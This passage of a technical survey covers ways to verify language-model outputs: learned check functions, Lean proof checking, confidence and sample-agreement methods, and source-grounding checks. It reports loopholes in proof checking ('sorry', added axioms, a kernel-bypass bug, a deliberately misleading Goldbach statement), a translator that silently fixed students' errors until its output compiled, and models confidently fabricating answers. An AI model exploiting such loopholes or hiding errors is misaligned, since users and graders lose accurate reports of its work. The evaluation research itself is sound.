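F1 is a standard measure of how well the set predicts the labels, and it is high only if the set accepts most of the successes and few of the failures. *T* is the number of choices made so far and *t* is how often the system has chosen this set, so the second term favours sets it has rarely chosen. *m* is the number of functions. *g* is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the successes and more than half of the failures, and 0 otherwise. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* are tuned for each task.

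The language model then receives examples of failures that the chosen set accepted and successes that it rejected, and diagnoses the set's loopholes and excessive restrictions. It writes up to three revised sets in a second call. After 20 rounds, the system returns the set with the best F1, preferring a smaller set when scores are close. The final sets had one to six functions.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka sort the functions into seven categories: format, surface wording, presence of required content, internal consistency, proxies for semantic or logical correctness, light numerical or symbolic computation, and guards against cheating. The search removed many tests for required content and added tests of consistency and logic. Format tests were the most common at the start and became even more common.

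The search used outputs from GPT-4.1. These are the results for the best set on each benchmark, with F1 as a percentage:

| Benchmark | F1 before search | F1 after search | F1 of the final set on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's outputs | GPT-4.1's accuracy without and with the functions as tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 | 36.7% → 43.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 39.0% → 42.9% |
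| ComplexFuncBench (calls to outside services) | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 | 61.7% → 63.3% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 34.7% → 51.7% |

The F1 scores after search are probably optimistic, because they come from the same labelled outputs that guided the search. The test on Gemini's outputs is harder, although it uses the same problems. The largest gain from search was 55 points, for a different ComplexFuncBench set, but there was no gain on Gemini's outputs, where the starting and final sets both scored 49.7.

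The results are also weaker evidence about output-only checks than they seem, because the functions can use the prompt as well as the output, and a language model extracts the fields they need from both. One function in the best AIME set requires the final answer to match a field called "reference_answer". That field must hold either an answer key or the extracting model's own solution, and this comparison probably accounts for much of the score. The other two functions in the set are closer to pure output checks. One rejects answers that state several different final results, and the other rejects text that looks unfinished or repetitive, such as text that contains the word "try" twelve times.

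Learned checks can also reject honest answers. The best set for ComplexFuncBench rejects any final message containing phrases such as "could not find", including a truthful report that no suitable flight exists.

### Proof checking

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can verify. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of Lean's logic. This check gives the strongest guarantee available for an output, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is.

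The software around the kernel has had loopholes. A proof can contain a placeholder, written "sorry", where an argument should be, or it can add the desired conclusion as an axiom. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without the usual kernel check. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

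A tool called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, closes these loopholes. It compiles each submission in isolation, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used it to grade AI proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Users still have to trust Comparator, the isolated environment and the kernel, which has had a bug that affected its soundness.

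Such precautions matter because AI now writes formal proofs in large numbers. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, argues that AI-generated code is an important signal but needs further tests, which nobody had yet run systematically on OpenAI's papers.

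### The swapped question

Every output-only check, however strong, computes *v(y)*, so it gives an answer *y* the same verdict for every prompt *x*. If *y* is correct for one prompt and wrong for another, the check must accept it for both or reject it for both. The function that returns the mean passes every execution check even when the user wants the median, because it would be a correct answer for a user who wanted the mean.

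AUROC measures this limit. Suppose 100 questions each have a correct answer that fits no other question. If the answers are reassigned so that no question keeps its own, all 100 are wrong. The texts are the same, so any output-only check gives them the same 100 scores as before, and its AUROC for separating the wrong cases from the right ones is exactly 0.5.

Models more often misread part of a question than answer a completely different one, and the same argument applies to the part they misread. Output-only checks reliably catch errors that would spoil an answer to any question, such as broken JSON, a false equation, a crash or an invalid step in a proof. If an answer restates the question, a program can compare the restatement with the rest of the answer, but the restatement is also output and may contain the same misreading.

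### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. If the user asked for a function that computes the median, a test might require that the list 1, 2, 9 give 2. A function that computes the mean returns 4 and fails. The expected value comes from the request, not the program, so the check uses a small part of the request as well as the output. If the user had asked for the mean, the expected value would be 4 and the same function would pass.

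Unit tests are therefore a mixed case. Running the code is an output-only check, but comparing its results with expected values also checks the output against the input, though only for the cases tested. A test on the list 1, 2, 3 would not distinguish a function that computes the mean from one that computes the median, because both are 2.

Expected values supplied by the user don't depend on how the model interpreted the request. But if the model misreads "median" as "average" and then writes its own tests, they will have 4 as the expected value for the first list, and the wrong program will pass.

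### Formal statements that miss the question

A proof checker certifies that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but checking whether that statement expresses what somebody asked in ordinary language requires comparing it with the input. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, compact means closed and bounded.) A correct formal version also requires the set to be non-empty and says that some point *x* in it satisfies *f(y)* ≤ *f(x)* for every *y* in the set. If the translation reverses the order of "some *x*" and "every *y*", it says only that for every *y* there is some *x* with *f(y)* ≤ *f(x)*. The proof then takes one line, since *x* can be *y* itself. The proof checker correctly accepts this proof, even though the statement no longer says that the function attains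 a maximum.

Mistakes like this occur even in carefully maintained collections. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open problems, in which contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful ones. One was a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as *x*² + 3*x* + 1. The Lean version required the coefficient of every power of *x* to be odd, including powers above the highest one present. Those coefficients are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any claim that all such polynomials have some property therefore had a valid proof, whatever the property was.

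About 87% of the corrected errors arose in translation. In most of the others, the original text left a convention unstated or was itself wrong. For example, Erdős Problem 728 asks, roughly, whether *a*!·*b*! can divide *n*!·(*a* + *b* − *n*)! when *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by a certain margin. The original text set no upper limit on *a* + *b*, so a literal translation missed the intended problem. One can solve the translated version by letting *a* equal *n*, which makes both products *n*!·*b*!, and choosing *b* large enough to meet the margin.

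Even the intended problem can be unclear. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a Lean statement of Erdős Problem 124. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, called the proof correct but explained that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one in the original paper. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count this as a faulty formalization. *Formal Conjectures* reports a different fault, an unintended extra assumption, and notes that the proof didn't use it. All three sources accept the proof itself.

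A misleading statement can also be deliberately hard to spot. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a fake version of Goldbach's conjecture, the open problem of whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It uses the fact that Lean's subtraction of natural numbers gives 0 when the result would be negative. A condition such as (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0 looks like *p* + *q* = *n*, but it also holds whenever *p* + *q* is smaller than *n*. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy this condition for every even number from 6 upwards. Karazoupis's statement passed all six kernel checks in an online version of Comparator.

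Comparator protects against errors when someone has fixed the formal statement in advance. The submission must then prove an identical statement from identical definitions, much as a unit test requires an expected value. Adamczewski and Bloom used it this way, and Bloom reviewed the statements that AI had translated for their benchmark. When one system writes both the statement and the proof, nothing ensures that the statement matches the original question.

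Software can help find bad formal statements, but only some of the checks are mechanical. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search a formal statement for contradictory assumptions or a counterexample, either of which is a fault regardless of the original problem. Across 13 overlapping versions of five benchmarks, the programs certified 398 defects. To find the remaining mismatches, they asked language models to compare each formal statement with the original problem. On 92 problems chosen for their known errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct.

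Translation software can also hide the error a user wants to find. *LeanSide* (2026) evaluates a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the Lean statement would not compile. The system revised its translation until it compiled, which silently corrected the student's mistake.

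A valid formal proof of a faithful statement establishes the theorem, but it doesn't certify an accompanying proof in ordinary language, which readers have to check separately. OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Its Lean proof used the existing statement in the Formal Conjectures library, so the theorem doesn't depend on OpenAI's own translation. But *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

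Comparing a statement with its original is easiest when the statement is short. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) found that some intermediate results in an AI-generated proof by Anthropic differ from those in the papers it follows. The final theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and an exponent *n* of at least 3, and its statement takes four lines of Lean. A reader who knows the notation can confirm that this is Fermat's claim without following any of the proof.

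## Confidence and agreement across repeated answers

When an answer has no code to run or equation to recompute, such as "30 days", output-only checks look for signs of uncertainty: low probabilities for the words, a low rating of the answer by the model itself, or different answers when the model responds to the same question several times.

### Token probabilities

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain in *SelfCheckGPT* why these probabilities might reveal errors. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, because Messi's name is common in its training data. After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, and the one the model writes may well be wrong.

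Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, their product is 0.324. Further tokens almost always lower the product, so a long answer looks suspect merely because it is long. A common correction is to average the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to taking their geometric mean, here 0.75. Minimum token probability, here 0.5, uses only the least likely token. This helps when a single word states the key fact, such as a number of days, because a low probability for that word would hardly affect the average over a long sentence.

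These scores require no extra answers, although some providers do not release the probabilities. Their main weakness is that they mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model that always gives a period of 60 days might write "60 days", "sixty days" or "a 60-day period". Each version can have a low probability even though all three mean the same thing.

### P(True) and stated confidence

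Kadavath and colleagues studied P(True) in the same work as P(IK), described earlier. P(True) assesses a finished answer, whereas P(IK) estimates success before there is one. The model is given the question and a proposed answer and asked to label the answer true or false, and the score is the probability it assigns to "true". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version whose prompt also includes other answers the model has given to the question and up to 20 solved examples.

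P(True) is not purely output-only, because the prompt includes the question and the model may detect an answer that doesn't fit it. But without a source, the model can only compare the answer with what it learned in training. If it learned something false, the same error can affect both the answer and the assessment.

A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as 95%. Stated confidence is calibrated if the model is right 80% of the time when it states 80%, and so on for other values. Calibration alone does not make stated confidence useful for finding errors. A model that states 82% for every answer and is right 82% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.5).

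Recent models still differ in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the test buried the evidence. Models that reason before answering generally seem better calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the chance of being right for five reasoning models, and 0.48 for the others. The non-reasoning models also gave coarser estimates, with 91% of their figures being multiples of five, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

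How often a model expresses unwarranted certainty also depends on how it is asked to answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) put a model in situations that should have left it uncertain. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to choose a number. Training can help. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model by rewarding justified confidence and penalising confident errors. Most of the model's remaining errors then came with low stated confidence.

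### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT requires only the model's text. It poses the same question *N* more times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ, and compares each sentence of the original answer with the new samples. In the most accurate version, a language model decides whether each sample supports the sentence. Support counts as 0, lack of support as 1, and an unclear reply as 0.5. The score is the average:

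*S* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x_N*) / *N*

If 5 of 20 samples support a sentence, 14 do not and one reply is unclear, the score is 14.5/20, or 0.725.

Manakul and colleagues also tried four cheaper comparisons:

- a small classifier trained to recognise contradictions;
- a measure of similarity between sentences;
- multiple-choice questions about the original answer, which another model answers from each sample;
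- word counts, which make a sentence suspect if it contains a word that is rare across the samples.

Five methods of measuring agreement across repeated answers were tested on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Passage scores from the language-model method correlated at 0.78 with the annotators' scores, compared with 0.74 for the contradiction classifier, 0.65 for word counts and at most 0.58 for GPT-3's token probabilities. Sampling more answers improved the results, with diminishing gains.

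The researchers then replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.86, so the samples were a good but incomplete substitute for a source.

Agreement checks can also raise false alarms over differences that don't matter. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) describes a check that compares five versions of a function call, the instruction an AI agent uses to start another program. The check could treat 3x² and 3\*x^2 as different answers. It also missed an error that the agent made all five times, which was to write a call for a list of whole numbers when the task was to average a list of decimal numbers.

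### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to ignore differences in wording. Their method samples several answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same as answers to "What is the capital of France?" A language model or a smaller classifier makes these judgements. The method then calculates the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups:

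SE(*x*) = −Σ *P*(*c* | *x*) ln *P*(*c* | *x*)

The sum runs over the groups *c*. *P*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that an answer to prompt *x* falls in group *c*, estimated from the token probabilities of the sampled answers. When token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version uses each group's share of the samples.

Suppose five answers to the contract question are "30 days", "thirty days", "The notice period is 30 days", "60 days" and "90 days". They split 3-1-1 by meaning, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

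SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.322 ≈ 0.95

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If every wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 5 (about 1.61), the maximum for five samples.

If all five answers give 30 days, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Five answers of 60 days also give 0. The formula has no term for the correct answer, so the entropy can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

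A small sample can also hide real variation. A model that answers "30 days" 70% of the time has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of giving that answer in all five samples.

Semantic entropy scores the question rather than each answer, so the 3-1-1 split has an entropy of 0.95 whichever of the five answers the user receives. Semantic entropy resembles an input-only check in this way, and the same AUROC ceiling applies when a prompt gets both right and wrong answers. SelfCheckGPT can give those answers different scores because it compares each answer with the samples.

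Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions and one set of maths problems. For each question, they drew ten samples and graded a separate answer generated with very little randomness. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning.

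Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. One model, asked what date the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method put these answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty, although both were right.

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims to what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. They say the method doesn't address consistent errors, such as misconceptions a model learned from its training data.

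### The DECK study: which scorer detects which error

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts wrong answers by the signals available to detect them. One axis is whether the model gives the same answer in repeated samples. The other is whether the tokens of the answer have high probability. Together they define four cells, whose initials give the study its name:

| Cell | Repeated samples | Token probability | Scorers predicted to detect the error |
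|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Different answers | High | Sample agreement, judges |
| Entrenched | Same answer | High | Judges from another provider |
| Confabulation | Different answers | Low | All three kinds |
| Knotted | Same answer | Low | Token probability, judges |

Here, an entrenched error is one that a model repeats confidently. It passes an agreement check because the samples match, and a token-probability check because the model gave the words high probability. A judge model may still detect the error unless it learned the same falsehood.

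Chauhan tested this map on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 500 questions from each of four datasets. The TriviaQA questions are trivia, the HaluEval questions were chosen to provoke false answers, the SelfAware questions are ones nobody can answer, and the PopQA questions cover both famous and obscure subjects. Chauhan applied fifteen scorers to each combination of model and dataset. Six measured agreement across five samples, including a version of semantic entropy, five used token probabilities, including P(True), and four were judges. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the three tested models, which also judged their own answers.

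No single kind of scorer was best in every case. On TriviaQA, a judge did best for Llama (AUROC 0.844) and P(True) did best for GPT-4o (0.675). The best scorer of each kind reached 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama on this dataset, but only 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.63 to 0.67 for Gemini. The two stronger models made fewer errors than Llama, but their errors were harder to detect.

#### The disagreement test

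Chauhan assigned answers to cells using the best agreement scorer and the best token-probability scorer for each combination of model and dataset. Chauhan set each scorer's threshold to maximise the share of wrong answers flagged minus the share of right answers flagged, then looked at the wrong answers on which the two kinds of scorer disagreed.

When sample agreement and token probability disagree, the answer must be in Drift or Knotted, because those two scores define the cells. Chauhan acknowledges this and relies on comparisons with the judge instead. On Llama's PopQA answers, 72% of disagreements between sample agreement and the judge fell in Entrenched or Knotted, the two cells where agreement should miss errors.

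The definitions of the error types partly determine even this comparison. Agreement accepts every answer in Entrenched and Knotted by definition, so a disagreement there always means that the judge flagged an error that agreement missed. In Drift and Confabulation, a disagreement always means that agreement flagged an error that the judge missed. The 72% therefore means that the judge caught most of the errors that only one method caught in this case. On GPT-4o's PopQA answers, 70% of the disagreements fell in Confabulation, where the judge missed errors that agreement caught, although the map predicts that judges can detect errors of this type.

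#### The external-label test

The other test uses labels that come with the questions. Chauhan predicted that answers to unanswerable questions and to questions about famous subjects would be mostly Entrenched, that HaluEval answers would be Entrenched or Knotted, and that answers about obscure subjects would be mostly Confabulation. In all twelve combinations of model and label, the most common cell was one Chauhan had predicted. With thresholds fitted on separate data, this held for eleven of the twelve.

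Some of these results are stronger than others:

- **Obscure subjects.** Confabulation had the largest share, at 38 to 50%. GPT-4o and Gemini also had many Entrenched answers here. Chauhan's explanation is that, when asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model sometimes settles on a common one such as "politician" and repeats it.
- **Famous subjects.** Between 53 and 87% of answers were Entrenched, but there were only 45 questions. The shares also include right answers, which tend to be confident and consistent too. Only Llama's result differed clearly from its results on subjects of middling fame.
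- **Unanswerable questions.** The Entrenched share was 62% for Llama, 72% for GPT-4o and 71% for Gemini. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the agreement scorer looked for exact matches and returned 0 for every question. The fitted threshold nevertheless put all the answers on the high-agreement side. Since 0 is the lowest possible score, these two figures are no evidence that the models repeated themselves.

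#### Unanswerable questions

The models rarely declined to answer the SelfAware questions. Chauhan classed 92.8% of Llama's responses, 90.6% of GPT-4o's and 88.0% of Gemini's as confident fabrications. The scorers had to distinguish these from the few responses that expressed uncertainty, which counted as correct. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scorers had an AUROC below 0.5, and the best, the Claude Sonnet judge, reached 0.528. P(True) fell to 0.331, from 0.675 on TriviaQA, which means fabrications usually scored higher than expressions of uncertainty.

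Only 47 of GPT-4o's 500 responses counted as correct, so most of these figures are imprecise. Four scorers were clearly below chance. Nine others also scored below 0.5, but their results could not be distinguished from chance. The fabrication rate is also uncertain, because a program recognised admissions of ignorance by phrases such as "I don't know" and "no definitive answer" and would count a sensible refusal in other words as a fabrication.

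Combining scorers did not help on SelfAware. Chauhan tried the best judge alone, the best judge paired with the best scorer of either other kind, and a weighted average of the top three scorers, and all gave AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.61. Combining scorers did help on ordinary questions. For GPT-4o on PopQA, the weighted average reached 0.857, compared with 0.789 for the best judge alone.

Chauhan also looked for a signal inside Llama, the only one of the three models with accessible activations. A probe trained on TriviaQA used the model's state at the last token of the response. At the final layer, its AUROC on SelfAware was 0.43. Probes at layers 8, 16 and 24 of 32 scored 0.63, 0.47 and 0.61. After a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 was distinguishable from chance, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.73. This result is weak evidence that Llama's activations contain some information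 about these errors, but the probe is far from a usable detector.

Chauhan recommends screening out unanswerable questions before scoring any answers. That is a job for input-only checks, such as the answerability probes described earlier.

### The audit of an on-device model

Sample agreement did much better in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, an August 2026 audit of Apple's on-device model. The model has about 3 billion parameters, and developers cannot access its token probabilities.

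The model's stated confidence did not help identify errors. It averaged 98.8% on factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.47, and none of three other small models exceeded 0.52. The researchers then asked whether a user could recognise errors from the text. They measured 15 features, such as length, readability, hedging and specificity, in 3,019 answers given with high confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong. A classifier using all 15 features had an AUROC of 0.55.

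The researchers also tested several cheap signals that need only one response, and compared them with agreement across five samples:

| Signal | AUROC on trivia | AUROC on maths word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging in the reasoning | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Response length | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement across five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Length was informative only on the maths problems, probably because the model writes more when a problem is hard. Once the researchers accounted for length, hedging added nothing. Agreement was the only signal that worked well on both tasks.

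They then made the system decline whenever the five samples disagreed too much. On 76 questions with false premises, the share of confident inventions fell from 75% to 2.6%. This contrasts with the SelfAware results and suggests that the small model's inventions often varied from sample to sample. Part of the improvement may also come from the method's strictness, because it withheld most answers to ordinary questions too. On 103 trivia questions, wrong answers fell from 59 to 5, but right answers also fell from 44 to 24. The method needs five times as much computation, which matters for a phone's battery life.

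### Repeated confident errors

Agreement across repeated answers measures how stable an answer is. It is evidence that the answer is true only if wrong answers vary more than right ones. They often do, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may spread its answers across many plausible guesses. But a model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer each time.

Stability also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model gives the same answer every time, so agreement is perfect for every question. A higher temperature reveals more variation, but the answers will still vary little if the model assigns nearly all the probability to one of them.

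Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats with the same meaning in its most likely answer and in 15 further samples at a temperature of 0.5. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more.

They then measured how well several checks separate each type of error from right answers. These are the lowest and highest AUROCs across four models and two datasets:

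| Check | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Probe on the answer, trained on the other dataset | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89 to 0.95 | 0.79 to 0.88 |

Semantic entropy does poorly largely because of how repeated errors are defined. The researchers selected errors that agreed across samples, so these errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers do vary. The lower scores for token probability, P(True) and the probes are more informative, because none of these checks measures agreement between samples, yet repeated errors are harder to detect with them too.

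These figures explain why agreement becomes less useful as random errors disappear. If *s* is the share of errors that are repeated, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = *s* × AUROC(repeated) + (1 − *s*) × AUROC(varying)

For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.461 on repeated errors and 0.882 on varying ones. If 20% of errors are repeated, the overall AUROC is about 0.80. If 60% are repeated, it falls to 0.63, even though the scores on each type are unchanged. A high overall AUROC can therefore hide a complete failure on confident errors. *Position* (2026), a critique of uncertainty measures for language models, makes the same argument.

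Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often repeated answers to hard questions agree but are wrong. The study used 265,000 samples, with 50 answers per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the full model gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples for 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. The larger model was therefore more consistent, though the two were about equally accurate overall. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would inflate these error rates.

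Agreement can still save computation. In a simulation on the same data, Ding stopped sampling once the answers had converged. This used 60% fewer samples and left the error rate of the majority answer unchanged.

Newer models also tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions. *MortarBench* (2026) tests AI agents on mortgage applications, with two sets of documents for each question. When GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer with one set, it was 6.8 times as likely to give a wrong answer with the other as when it had answered correctly. The ratio ranged from 3.0 to 10.7 across models, and *MortarBench* attributes the overwhelming majority of errors to consistent false beliefs. The ratio alone doesn't establish this, because differences in difficulty between questions also raise it. If a model failed at random on half of its attempts at the hardest fifth of questions and on 1% of its attempts at the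 rest, the ratio would be about 7, even though the model had no fixed wrong answer to any question.

A repeated error doesn't always mean that the model lacks the right information. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a question asking which musician recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. Given the options Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, the model chose Clapton, although he was associated with the All-Stars. The model may link the record label so strongly with Clapton that this outweighs the condition ruling him out. On similar questions about scientists, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of only 0.58 and semantic entropy 0.53, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 on trivia.

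The format of a question can also produce agreement. When Ding shuffled the four options of 48 GPQA questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same for only 56% of them. For the rest, high agreement on a letter could be partly due to its position. All the samples in an ordinary agreement check share one prompt, so they also share any error it causes, such as one due to the user's remark in the contract example.

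When one model repeats an error, another model may not make it. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. Tan and colleagues could therefore improve detection by adding a probe on a second model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise finds that disagreement with other models helps flag wrong answers that a model gives consistently.

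Different models' errors are not always independent. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 15 (67%). Their general preferences among the options would have produced a match only 31% of the time.

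## Checks of an answer against its source

A grounding check compares an answer with its source, so it can catch an error that a model repeats with full confidence. For example, if a model answers "30 days" ten times but the source clause requires 60, comparing the answers with one another would not reveal the error. Developers use such checks mostly in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), where a search system finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt.

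### From an answer to a verdict

Most grounding checks have four steps. Suppose a contract's termination clause reads "Either party may terminate this agreement by giving 60 days' notice", and the model answers, "Under the termination clause, you must give 30 days' notice in writing."

1. Split the answer into separate claims. This answer makes three: ending the contract requires 30 days' notice, the termination clause sets the notice period, and notice must be in writing.
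2. Find the passages that bear on each claim. For the first two, this is the termination clause. For the third, it might be another clause on how the parties send notices.
3. Decide whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or are silent on it. The termination clause contradicts the first claim and supports the second. If nothing in the contract mentions writing, the contract is silent on the third.
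4. Combine the verdicts. Under a strict rule, one claim without support is enough to fail the answer. Some checks instead report the share of supported claims, here one in three.

The share can mislead. If the model added nine correct details about the contract, the share would rise to 10 out of 12, but the number the user asked for would still be wrong.

The first two steps affect the verdict. A claim needs enough context to make sense alone, since nobody can check "it requires 30 days" without knowing what "it" is. Its evidence may also be spread across several texts. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that John worked at Company A before Company B. One text mentions only that he worked at Company A, and another only that Company B was his last job. Together they support the claim, but a check that compares it with one text at a time would wrongly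 flag it as unsupported.

Even a supported claim can go beyond the source. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, asked four commercial systems for the quarterly revenue of a fictional company. The source read "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". One system repeated the figure, one rounded it to "over $847 million", and one called it "revenue", which assumes the user meant total revenue. All of these answers count as supported. If the user asks whether the company is doing well, the model must also choose a standard for doing well, which the source may not provide. Sarkar and colleagues propose labels for different kinds of support, such as quotation, paraphrase, deduction and inference that needs an extra assumption, so that readers could see which supported claims to check more closely.

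### Classifiers, judges and patterns

An *entailment classifier* is a model, usually a small one, trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It takes little compute to run, but a long source usually has to be split into chunks first. Metropolitansky and Larson tested a classifier called AlignScore by scoring a claim against each chunk of the source and averaging the highest scores. A claim whose support is split between two chunks can score low against both.

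A judge that receives the source can combine clauses and do simple arithmetic, though it may make the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. How well judges do depends on which model wrote the answer. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave judges questions about company financial reports, the relevant source text and an answer. GPT-5 flagged 93% of the unsupported answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, but only 66% of those from GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 flagged 86% and 40%, respectively. One likely reason is that the larger model's errors are more fluent and plausible. The exact figures are uncertain because the labels came from another automatic detector, cross-checked by two other models.

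A judge that doesn't see the source has the same weakness as P(True). It might approve the wrong answer because 30 days is a common notice period.

An ordinary program can compare the names, dates and amounts in an answer with those in its source. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built such a check into a system that helps an expert in Germany write damage reports on medical devices. The program extracts dates, numbers and identifiers from both the source material and the report. It allows for differences in format, so 2024-11-03 matches 03.11.2024. For free text, it measures how similar each statement is to the source, using shared words and *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

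Sigloch and Benzmüller inserted false content into some texts, removed important content from others, and ran each component 100 times:

| Content and method | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers, by pattern | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases, by rules of meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements, by similarity | 72% | 65% |

These results come from one kind of document and one expert, and the errors were planted. Detection rates don't show how many correct statements the checks flagged. In a small trial of six reports, half of them written with the system, the expert worked 30% faster overall when using it but spent twice as long on the final review.

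Similarity to the source is a poor guide to whether the source supports an answer, because a plausible invention can resemble the source more closely than a loose but correct paraphrase does. For example, the false claim "The contract requires 30 days' notice" differs from the true statement by only one number. A pattern check that looks for the number in the source would catch the error, unless the contract also mentions 30 days elsewhere, such as in the deadline for paying an invoice.

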